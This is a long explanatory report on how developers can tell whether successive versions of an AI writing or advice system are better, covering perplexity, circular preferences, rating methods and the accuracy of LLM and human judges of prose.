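L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 2.5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.5 equally likely tokens.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity to compare models from different companies and inform shared safety standards. Companies would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, in which GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 had one of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These figures correspond to average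 (geometric mean) probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a note for the evaluation organisation METR, calculates that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Log-perplexity can be measured without a judge, each of millions of tokens adds information, and even a very good predictor can still improve. A similar measure for prose would be useful for detecting small gains.

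Pachocki proposed the measure for pacing AI development, though, not for choosing between two advisers. OpenAI applied it to a set of its own code kept out of training. Even on fiction, the measure would reward a model as much for predicting bad sentences in bad stories as for predicting good sentences in good ones.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with the company's own loss figures and several criticisms. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it describes a model only as it is at the end of pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which developers reward the model for things like solving science problems and being a helpful assistant. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss,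 about 0.90, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, well below o3.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, picks out two more of Anthropic's points about a limit on loss. Such a limit would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time to find better ways of training models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives an extreme example of how perplexity can fail to track ability. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives some real words a probability of zero, but it could be arbitrarily capable at everything else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the choice of tokens also affects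 perplexity, so figures for different families of models may not be comparable.

Ivanov also used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much progress perplexity doesn't capture. Among models with equal perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so by this estimate about half the progress would have happened even if perplexity had stayed the same.

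A more basic problem is that perplexity can't show whether a step of iterated amplification worked, though it could show that a developer has a better starting point. Pachocki reports that letting a model reason step by step before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity, so a system that thinks for an hour would get the same score as one that answers immediately. If the developers then distil the amplified answers into a model that has finished pretraining, the base model's perplexity doesn't change either.

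### From checkable tasks to prose and advice

Reinforcement learning does improve scores on tests with right answers, and there is good reason to expect some of those gains to carry over to advice, because much of the advice given to the nurse can be checked. A system that is better at arithmetic and at following long instructions is more likely to notice the £4,000 repayment and subtract it from her savings. But it may be no better at telling her kindly that the plan won't work, or at judging how much longer she can stand the night shifts.

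In January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman admitted that a gain in checkable work had not carried over to writing. Users had complained that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman answered, "I think we just screwed that up." He said OpenAI had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one thing while working on another. He hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5.

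A company has little reason to invent such a failure, so the admission is some evidence, although users' complaints are not a blind comparison. But the admission doesn't show that training on reasoning damaged the model's prose, because GPT-5.2 wasn't built from GPT-4.5, even though it came later. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 might therefore have written better than GPT-4o but worse than GPT-4.5.

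Perplexity matches users' judgment surprisingly well in this case. As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures, the perplexity of GPT-5.2's base model was hardly better than GPT-4's, while GPT-4.5's was about level with that of the much later GPT-5.5. A developer who went by perplexity would have picked GPT-4.5 as the better writer, as users did, while one who went by OpenAI's claims about professional work would have picked GPT-5.2. This is only one pair of models, and OpenAI measured perplexity on code. But Ivanov found that in open models perplexity on code rises and falls closely with perplexity on web text, so the match with users' judgment may not be a coincidence. Good prose may depend more on pretraining than good reasoning does.

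If so, GPT-5.5 should have roughly caught up with GPT-4.5. Readers could test this by comparing stories from GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 without knowing which model wrote which. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that OpenAI quietly retired GPT-4.5, so this test may be difficult outside the company. An old model can serve as an anchor only if people can still run it or have saved enough of its writing.

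The evidence on later models is thin and mixed. GPT-5.5's high score on GDPval suggests that its professional documents are good, but experts who grade a stage plan are mostly not grading its prose. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models, reported in November that some users found GPT-6.2 Astra's communication confusing. One reviewer had asked it to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later, the model stopped to ask which of two obscurely named video files another part of the system had written to, which the reviewer couldn't have known. This is poor communication from a very capable system, but it is little evidence of how the model writes a story.

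Broader evidence suggests that gains on verifiable tasks carry over only partly to open-ended ones. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as well as on coding and optimisation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Both can be right, because performance on open-ended tasks can improve more slowly than performance on verifiable ones. METR's tasks are also closer to research and engineering than to fiction or career advice, so its results are weak evidence about either.

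If gains on checkable tasks carry over only partly to writing, inferring that writing has improved is much safer over many steps than over one. Suppose each step adds 50 Elo points on checkable tasks and an average of 10 points in writing, with a standard deviation of 20 in the writing gain. Writing would then get worse in about 31 percent of steps, even though every step improved performance on the checkable tasks. After nine steps, if the gains vary independently, the chance that writing was worse than at the start would be only about 7 percent. Both percentages depend on the average gain in writing and how much it varies, which a developer can estimate only by directly comparing the writing of several versions.

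## Whether "better" forms a single scale

Comparing several versions directly can give results that don't fit any ranking. Suppose three readers compare the answers that versions A, B and C of an advice system gave the nurse. One cares most about correct figures, another about kindness, and the third about how easy the advice is to follow. Each reader ranks the versions consistently.

| Reader's main concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
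|---|---|---|---|
| Correct figures | A | B | C |
| Kindness | B | C | A |
| Ease of following | C | A | B |

Among three readers, two can prefer A to B, two can prefer B to C, and two can prefer C to A, without any of them making a mistake. The Marquis de Condorcet described this circular pattern, an example of intransitivity, in elections in 1785. Adding more readers with the same three tastes in equal numbers would produce the same circle.

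One person's preferences can also form a circle if they choose whichever option is better on two of three criteria. In 1954 the American mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between pairs of imaginary marriage partners, whose intelligence, looks and wealth followed the pattern in the table. Seventeen of them had circular preferences.

Suppose the developer built C first, then B, then A. Each new version beats its predecessor by two votes to one, a lead of 120 Elo points. The leads add up to 240 points, so A should win 80 percent of its comparisons with C. In fact A loses 67 percent of them. A developer who compares each version only with its predecessor can't discover this, because the win rates of B over C and A over B always fit a single scale.

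If the next candidate resembles C, it will beat A and pass the gate as an improvement. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) proves that a rule that uses only such preferences can accept versions in a circle forever, even when every measurement is exact.

Comparing A with C reveals the circle, but a Bradley–Terry rating doesn't show it. With 90 comparisons per pair, each version beats one rival 60 to 30 and loses to the other by the same score, so each wins 90 of its 180 comparisons. Maximum likelihood matches these totals by giving all three versions the same strength. The model therefore predicts an even split for every pair, although each pair actually split 60 to 30.

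Circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are easy to find when criteria conflict. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and length of output as voters, and applies them to language models' results on an exam with 57 subjects. In 51 of the subjects, at least one set of three measures put three models in a circle. The search covered 20 sets of measures and every group of three models, so the result doesn't show that circles are typical.

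### Splitting win rates into two parts

Most tables of win rates lie somewhere between a perfect ranking and a perfect circle. A statistician can split such a table into a ranked part, which fits on one scale, and a cyclic part, which doesn't. The method finds the strengths r that minimise

Σ nᵢⱼ × (ℓᵢⱼ − (rᵢ − rⱼ))²

where nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j, and ℓᵢⱼ is the logarithm of the odds that i beats j. The differences rᵢ − rⱼ are the ranked part, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. If one scale fits perfectly, the leads around any closed loop of matches add up to zero and nothing remains.

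Yuan and colleagues ran four matches between their self-rewarding models, and these form a loop. The leads at each step add up to 86 Elo points more than M3's direct lead over the baseline. The method spreads this gap evenly over the four matches because each had the same number of prompts.

| Match | Observed lead | Ranked part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 against baseline | −1 | −22.5 | 21.5 |
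| M2 against M1 | 163 | 141.5 | 21.5 |
| M3 against M2 | 128 | 106.5 | 21.5 |
| M3 against baseline | 204 | 225.5 | −21.5 |

If the four results are independent, the 86 points have a margin of error of about 72, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a cyclic part can exist without a circle in which each model beats the next, and there is no such circle here, because M3 beat both of the opponents it met.

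### Spinning tops

Research on games suggests that circles are most common at middle levels of skill. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) describes the strategies in a game as forming a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how much circularity there is at that level. The top is narrow at the bottom because there are few ways to lose to everyone. It is widest in the middle, where players have many different styles, each of which beats some opponents and loses to others. It narrows again towards the tip because the strongest players have few weaknesses that a particular style can exploit. The paper reports this shape in all nine games it examined.

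"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" also proves that Go contains a circle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. In the proof, each strategy identifies itself by where it places its early stones, while either side can still win, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a prearranged list. Nobody plays Go like this, so the theorem shows how complicated the game could be, but not how often real players meet circles.

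Circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, may not become rarer with skill in writing as they do in games. Winning is the only aim in Go, so every strong player has to fix the same weaknesses. A spare novelist and an ornate one can both be excellent, and readers who prefer one may still prefer that one if both improve. As writing systems stop making the mistakes that everybody dislikes, differences of taste could decide a larger share of comparisons, and circles might become more common. Advice is probably somewhere in between, since everyone wants the nurse's budget to add up but people disagree about how blunt an adviser should be.

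### Beating the best Go programs

Even among the strongest players, a high rating doesn't mean that a player is better in every situation. The Go program KataGo is much stronger than any human, but according to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), programs trained specifically to beat it won more than 97 percent of their games against it by tricking it into serious blunders. Amateurs easily beat these programs but lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle, and the margins are all far too large to be due to chance. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program.

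KataGo's rating is a good guide to its results against ordinary opponents, because the rating comes from games against them. But KataGo isn't better than the amateur by Christiano's strict definition, since anyone facing the specially trained program would rather have the amateur on their side.

An unusual user can have the same effect on an advice system as an opponent. A new version might answer nearly every ordinary question better but give in to someone who argues with it for an hour, when the old version didn't. A random sample of ordinary prompts would probably miss this, so the developer would have to search for such cases, for example by training another model to find prompts on which the new version does worse than the old one.

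### Circular judgments by language models

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, compared 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's instructions. Each judge saw each pair of answers twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its preferences. For four groups of three models, they counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were circular.

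| Strength of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two close | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Best two close, third clearly behind | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge who tossed a coin for each pair among three answers would make circular choices 25 percent of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular. GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better, and the order of the answers affected its choices on more than 96 percent of instructions. Its circular choices mostly show that it couldn't tell the answers apart.

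GPT-4-Turbo's circles are harder to interpret. Suppose three answers do have a true order, and a judge gets each pair right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of a circle is then

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q)

A judge who is right 91 percent of the time would make circular choices on about 8 percent of instructions, so occasional mistakes could explain even the highest figure in GPT-4-Turbo's column. But GPT-4-Turbo still made some circular choices on instructions where the order in which it saw the answers didn't affect any of its choices. Xu and colleagues think the judge may apply criteria that lead to circular choices when answers are close in quality. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar explanation, in which a model's choices come from a mixture of several consistent orderings, much like the three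 readers' choices.

Counting circles treats a narrow miss the same as a complete reversal, so Xu and colleagues also predicted each preference from the other two, by multiplying odds as the Bradley–Terry model does, and measured how far the prediction was from the judge's actual preference. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the difference averaged 0.112 when there were clear gaps between the models and 0.143 when all three were close.

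A judge like GPT-4-Turbo most often forms circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, when the systems it compares are close in quality. Successive versions in iterated amplification are close by design, so a developer who uses such a judge will usually be making this kind of comparison.

Most of the circularity disappears when the judgments are averaged over many instructions. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models, which form 1,140 groups of three. When the judge saw each pair in both orders, they found no group in which the average win rates went in a circle. A few circles appeared when the judge saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. The ranking still depended on the choice of opponent, and only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank whichever model served as the fixed opponent. For example, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, but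 GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68 percent of the time.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) found that newer judges also make circular choices when comparing long explanatory answers, in 4.7 percent of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates aren't directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' because the study left out cases in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons. It also excluded requests for personal advice and creative writing, the two kinds of text that matter most for this report.

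### Circles in human votes

Three studies from 2026 test for the same problem in people's votes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) splits votes from Chatbot Arena into ranked and cyclic parts, using 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and leaving out ties. The cyclic part made up 4.2 percent of the total, measured by squared log odds. In simulations where a single scale fitted perfectly, random error produced a cyclic part of 2.5 percent on average, and the cyclic part reached 4.2 percent in fewer than 1 in 100 simulations.

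This is good evidence that a single scale fits people's votes closely but not exactly. Xing warns that the votes come from many people and prompts, and that combining them can create circles even if every voter is consistent, so it is hard to say why the circles arise. The cause matters less to a developer, because a gate that uses a panel of judges combines votes across people and prompts in the same way.

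*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines seven tables of preferences between models, four of which contain a cycle. In a table for questions about images, Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, which beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. One of the two tables for image generators and an older table for chatbots also contain cycles, but there was none among five more recent text models.

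Some of these circles are probably noise. In the circle of image generators, the winners took only 51 or 52 percent of the votes. Four of the eight generators in that table won between 48 and 52 percent of the votes against one another. Among four equally good systems, there are four groups of three. Random error makes each group circular a quarter of the time, so we would expect about one circle by chance. Every table also had one model that beat all the others, so a circle lower down doesn't prevent developers from picking the best model.

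Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes and found little sign of circles. Models of preference that allow circles reduced the error in predicting new votes by at most about 0.02 percent, and did worse than a single scale on pairs of systems that were not in their training data. But the single scale underestimated how lopsided the votes were between two versions of the same model. The log odds were 1.37 times what the ratings implied (interval 1.20 to 1.76), so a predicted win rate of 70 percent became 76 percent.

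Bakshi and colleagues explain this with an old example from the theory of choice. When two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, most listeners agree on which is better. Choosing between one of them and a different piece is a matter of taste, so opinions divide more evenly. Their main estimate excludes ties, which made up 44 percent of votes between versions and 35 percent between unrelated models. When they counted ties as half wins, the factor fell to 1.19. The estimate is based on only 17 pairs of versions, though a smaller set of votes from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction.

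The result suggests that two systems can be close in different ways. The three close models in Xu and colleagues' table came from three companies and had similar win rates, but each could have its own strengths, which a circle requires. Two versions of one system may be nearly identical except in one respect, which gives judges less to disagree about. A bootstrapping step that only corrects arithmetic is therefore unlikely to start a circle, but one that makes advice more accurate and also colder could, even if the new version's lead over its predecessor is just as small.

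### Rating against a pool of opponents

To make rankings less dependent on one opponent, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament that compares every system with every other and combines the results using a Bradley–Terry model. After correction for length, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 95.0 to 96.4 percent. Adding a twentieth system would take 19 matches instead of one. They reduce this to about five, with almost no loss of accuracy, by choosing opponents near the new system's estimated strength.

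A developer could put all the older versions and some outside systems in the pool. This would reveal A's loss to C, but the ratings would depend on which systems are in the pool. If the developer adds an exact copy of C to the three-reader example, B gains a second opponent that it usually beats and A usually loses to. B now wins 56 percent of its comparisons and A only 44 percent, although neither has changed. This problem is realistic because a series of small bootstrapping steps fills a pool with near-copies.

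Near-copies can even make the rating put the wrong system first. In an example adapted from Xing, A is the best of three systems and beats both B and C 60 percent of the time. B and C are so alike that judges easily notice C's one flaw, so B beats C 88 percent of the time. After 100 comparisons per pair, B has 128 wins and A has 120. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore rates B above A, even though A beat both other systems and the preferences don't form a circle.

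When a developer is choosing between two versions, votes comparing them directly are better evidence than their ratings. Bakshi and colleagues estimate from simulations that about 260 direct votes give the win rate between two related models to within about 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents leave an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many the developer collects.

### Methods that allow circles

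Another option is to treat circular judgments as mistakes and remove them before training or rating. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) does this on the grounds that circles often come from unreliable judgments. It also acknowledges that some circles reflect real trade-offs, such as accuracy against creativity, so filtering may remove valid preferences. In the three-reader example, filtering would remove the only evidence that A lacks something C had.

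Nash averaging, which David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2018, accounts for circular results, in which one system beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. It is based on a game in which two players each pick a system, and the player with the stronger system in that match scores the size of its lead. The method finds a mixture of systems, such as A half the time and B half the time, that no single system beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, it uses the most evenly spread one. It then rates every system by its average lead against that mixture.

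For the three readers' versions, the solution picks each version a third of the time, and all three get a rating of zero. If the developer adds a copy of C, C and its copy split C's third, and no rating changes. In the example adapted from Xing, the solution always picks A, because A beats every other version. The method therefore avoids both problems that near-copies cause in a round-robin rating.

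The method can be unstable, however. A system that beats every rival 51 percent of the time gets all the weight, but if one of those results slips to 49 percent, much of the weight can move elsewhere. Such reversals are likely when the gains between versions are small. A real circle, in which three systems each beat one of the others, also causes trouble for iterated amplification, because the next round has to start from one system and the method recommends a mixture of three. The developer does at least learn that no version is simply the best, which three equal Bradley–Terry ratings wouldn't reveal.

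### A separate scale for each criterion

In the three-reader example, no single reader's ranking goes in a circle. A developer could therefore rate accuracy, kindness and ease of following separately, and see that A is more accurate than C but less kind and harder to follow. If the developer adds up the marks, the totals can't go in a circle, because they are numbers. But the developer has to decide how much accuracy should count against kindness, and judges have to use the marks consistently.

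Hamm and Zhang's rule accepts a new version only if the average score improves by a set margin and no category of task falls too far below a fixed earlier level. They tested it on a language model that repeatedly edited its own prompt for reasoning tasks. Without the check on each category, 13 of 30 runs at some point accepted a version that had become much worse in one category while the average rose, compared with none of 30 when the check was used.

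A computer could mark the answers to those tasks. For advice, someone has to list the criteria in advance, and the check will miss losses on any criterion left off the list. A check that allows no losses can also stop progress altogether. Each of the readers' three versions is worse than each of the others on at least one criterion, so such a check would reject both the step from C to B and the step from B to A. This rule is close to Christiano's strict definition of "better", so perhaps few real improvements would satisfy that definition.

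### Measuring the problem in writing and advice

None of these studies had people compare every pair among several successive versions of a writing or advice system. A developer who has kept five versions could do this by having judges compare all ten pairs on a fresh set of prompts. Each judge would take three versions' answers to the same prompt and compare all three pairs, with other work between comparisons. Judges would later repeat some of the comparisons. They would also say which answer was better on each criterion.

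The repeated comparisons would show how often to expect noise to produce a circle, where a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the answers have a true order, a judge who makes the same choice 82 percent of the time when shown a pair again is getting about 90 percent of pairs right, and should produce a circle on about 9 percent of prompts. If judges produced circles on 20 percent of prompts, noise alone would be a poor explanation. The ratings by criterion would then show whether the circles came from trade-offs, such as accuracy against kindness.

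The developer would also need to know whether the average win rates form a circle. Most statistical tests assume they don't, so a small study that finds no circle proves very little. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the assumption. Its test measures how far the results are from the nearest circular set of win rates, and confirms an order only if that distance is too large to be due to chance. Suppose the second of three versions beats the first 55 percent of the time, the third beats the second equally often, and the third beats the first 60 percent of the time. By a rough calculation, the test would need about 400 independent comparisons per pair to have an 80 percent chance of confirming the order.

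For a developer, the most useful result would be how often a version that beat its predecessor loses to a version two or more steps older. If that happened after one promotion in fifty, an occasional match against an old version would be enough. If it happened after one in five, the developer would need to compare every candidate with several older versions before promoting it.

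## Whether judges of writing recognise the better text

A match against an older version is informative only if the judge tends to pick the better text. Suppose one text in each pair really is better, and the judge picks it with probability a, whichever system wrote it. If the new system wrote the better text in a share p of the pairs, the judge will prefer the new system's text in a share

0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5)

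A perfect judge (a = 1) gives the true win rate, and a judge who guesses (a = 0.5) gives 50 percent whatever the true rate is. Between those extremes, mistakes shrink the new system's measured lead, so detecting it takes more comparisons. The table shows the effect when the new system's true win rate is 55 percent. Researchers have measured all the accuracies in it on writing, except the perfect judge's.

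| Judge picks the better text | Measured win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55.0% | 780 |
| 81.8% | 53.2% | 1,900 |
| 78% | 52.8% | 2,500 |
| 73% | 52.3% | 3,700 |
| 53.9% | 50.4% | 130,000 |
| 52.7% | 50.3% | 270,000 |

A developer with enough prompts can have a language model make 3,700 comparisons for little money, but nobody is likely to write 270,000 prompts to test one small step.

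The formula covers only judge noise, because it assumes that the judge is equally likely to be wrong whichever system wrote the better text. Judge bias breaks that assumption. Suppose the judge is right with probability a + b when the new system's text is better, and a − b when the old system's is. The measured win rate is then

0.5 + (2a − 1)(p − 0.5) + b

More comparisons don't remove the bias b. With a at 73 percent, a true win rate of 55 percent raises the measured one only 2.3 points above 50 percent, so a bias of 2.3 points against the new system hides the improvement. A bias in its favour can make a decline look like progress. If the new system truly wins only 45 percent of pairs but gains 10 points because its texts are longer, its measured win rate is 57.7 percent. About 330 comparisons would then be enough to seemingly confirm an improvement, and more would make that wrong conclusion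 look more certain.

Consistent judgments don't show that a judge recognises the better text. *SAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's repeated ratings of literary texts agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time, so the ratings contain little random error. But a judge that always chose the longer text would agree with itself every time.

### Two benchmarks with different answers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The story with more upvotes counted as the better one. To make the votes more meaningful, the researchers left out stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with nearly equal totals. They also required the winner to be the newer story, so that it couldn't have won just by being online longer.

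The best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner 73 percent of the time, while small open models were right 56 to 60 percent of the time. Fein and colleagues then trained small models on 43,827 older pairs from the same forum, and the best of these picked the winner 78 percent of the time.

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports much lower figures on another benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. Twenty language models wrote texts in 51 categories, from eulogies to science fiction. The researchers discarded texts with factual errors or bad grammar, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The benchmark consists of 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in which at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the lengths didn't differ greatly.

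Fourteen language models picked the preferred text 53.9 percent of the time on average. Four standard reward models, which give each text a score that developers use to train other models, averaged 52.7 percent. But a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing got 81.8 percent right in English and 73.3 percent in Chinese.

The researchers conclude that explicit reasoning may be necessary for judging style and creativity. Their results only weakly support this, because two other reward models that reason before judging scored between 50 and 63 percent, and general-purpose models with extra reasoning did no better than those without. In LitBench, training a judge to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72 percent. The 52.7 percent figure is also slightly unreliable, because Nvidia designed one of the four standard models to score mathematics, and that model's English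 results match another model's in all but one genre, which looks like a copying error.

Scores on the two benchmarks differ mainly because the pairs of texts differ. Two judges were tested on both. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70 percent on LitBench and 57 percent on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 71 and 49 percent. LitBench uses stories that people posted on a forum, and those people probably vary more in skill than the 20 leading language models that wrote the texts in WritingPreferenceBench. WritingPreferenceBench also leaves out texts with obvious mistakes. LitBench uses upvotes to decide which story is better, but upvotes also measure popularity, which a judge may be able to predict without recognising good prose.

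A follow-up by Fein and colleagues suggests that AI-written stories are harder to judge. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their trained judge to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. Readers preferred the judge's top choice 57 percent of the time and its bottom choice 41 percent of the time, which is a small gap for the best and worst of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices did no better than chance.

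Judges would probably be less accurate than the table shows when comparing two successive versions of a system. Both benchmarks leave out pairs that people found nearly equal, and a small bootstrapping step will produce many such pairs.

### Newer judges and longer texts

Newer models have not done much better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges including GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a sample of WritingPreferenceBench. The judges averaged 57.8 percent accuracy, and the best, Qwen3-32B, reached 64 percent. A written marking scheme raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 53 to 57 percent but did not help the others. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

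Short texts also leave out much of what makes a novel good. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) had 15 avid readers compare human and machine translations of the first 8,000 words of 15 recent novels. After reading both versions in full, the readers preferred the human translation in 19 of 30 cases, which could easily be chance. When they compared the same texts in passages of about 300 words, they preferred it in 522 of 772 cases (68 percent), which is statistically significant even though all the judgments came from the same few readers and books.

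All the automatic measures that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including LLM judges, scored the machine translations higher than the human ones. A developer who relied on these measures would have chosen the version readers liked less. The readers were also biased towards whichever version they believed was human, although they guessed correctly in only 17 of 30 cases.

The study cost about $4,000, or roughly $130 per reader per book. At that price, the 780 comparisons needed to detect a true win rate of 55 percent would cost about $100,000, even if readers never made a mistake.

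*From Personas to Plot* (2026) is more favourable to LLM judges. The researchers checked comments by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini on stories of 20 and 100 pages, and found that the text generally justified the comments. But a judge can make fair comments about two stories and still prefer the worse one. The researchers also read each comment before deciding whether they agreed with it, which could have swayed them, just as seeing GPT-4's answer first swayed Recchia and colleagues' participants.

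Training a judge may help with long texts, as it did in LitBench. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a small model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' reviews. Its ratings of book-length stories were closer to people's ratings than those of GPT-4o, a much larger model.

Judges may be better at detecting an average difference between two methods than at choosing between individual stories. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026) compared stories written from complete instructions with stories whose instructions arrived a piece at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra judged 960 pairs of stories, and three people judged 50.

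| Quality, marked from 1 to 5 | Lead of complete instructions, LLM judges | Lead of complete instructions, people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | +0.48 | +0.53 |
| Craft | +0.25 | +0.46 |
| Suits its genre | +0.23 | +0.35 |
| Originality | −0.08 | +0.19 |

Individual people's marks varied widely, but on average people favoured the same method as the models on everything except originality. With only 50 pairs, the lead people gave one method on originality could be due to chance. A developer could therefore put some trust in the model judges when a step improves structure, but less when it is meant to make stories more original.

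Some research on amplification lacks even a small comparison of this kind. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small model write science-fiction stories, criticise each other's drafts and revise their own. GPT-4o gave the revised stories higher marks than stories written in one go on all five criteria, including 3.96 against 3.41 out of five for characters. Nine students marked only revised stories, so their marks can show whether GPT-4o marks as people do, but not whether people prefer the revised stories.

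### Experts and ordinary readers

How much people agree with one another limits how much any judge can agree with them. Researchers often measure agreement between people with Cohen's kappa or a similar statistic (κ), which is 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree.

To see what a value of κ means for a judge, suppose that each pair has a majority view, which every reader shares with probability q. If readers choose both options about equally often overall,

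κ = (2q − 1)²

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, measured agreement within two groups, 28 readers trained in university creative writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. The readers compared excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, some written by trained writers and some by AI models working from a prompt. On writing quality, κ was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers. By the formula, a judge that always chose the favourite of a group's majority would agree with a single expert about 82 percent of the time and with a single general reader about 64 percent of the time.

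A larger panel can overcome this kind of disagreement. A vote among 25 general readers would match the majority view of general readers about 93 percent of the time, but experts may not share that view. The study's odds ratios convert to win rates for the AI excerpt of about 27 percent among experts and about 57 percent among general readers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then trained a model on each author's complete works. Both groups now preferred the AI excerpts for quality, the experts 58 percent of the time and the general readers 70 percent. Both panels would therefore have chosen the trained model over the human writers, but they would have reached opposite verdicts on the prompted models, so no judge could have agreed with both panels on those.

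Ordinary readers and experts may prefer different texts because they look for different qualities. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found that when readers explained their choices, ordinary readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and syntax served the meaning. A developer who wants clear business letters may reasonably prefer the ordinary readers' verdict, but someone building a system for literary novelists probably wouldn't.

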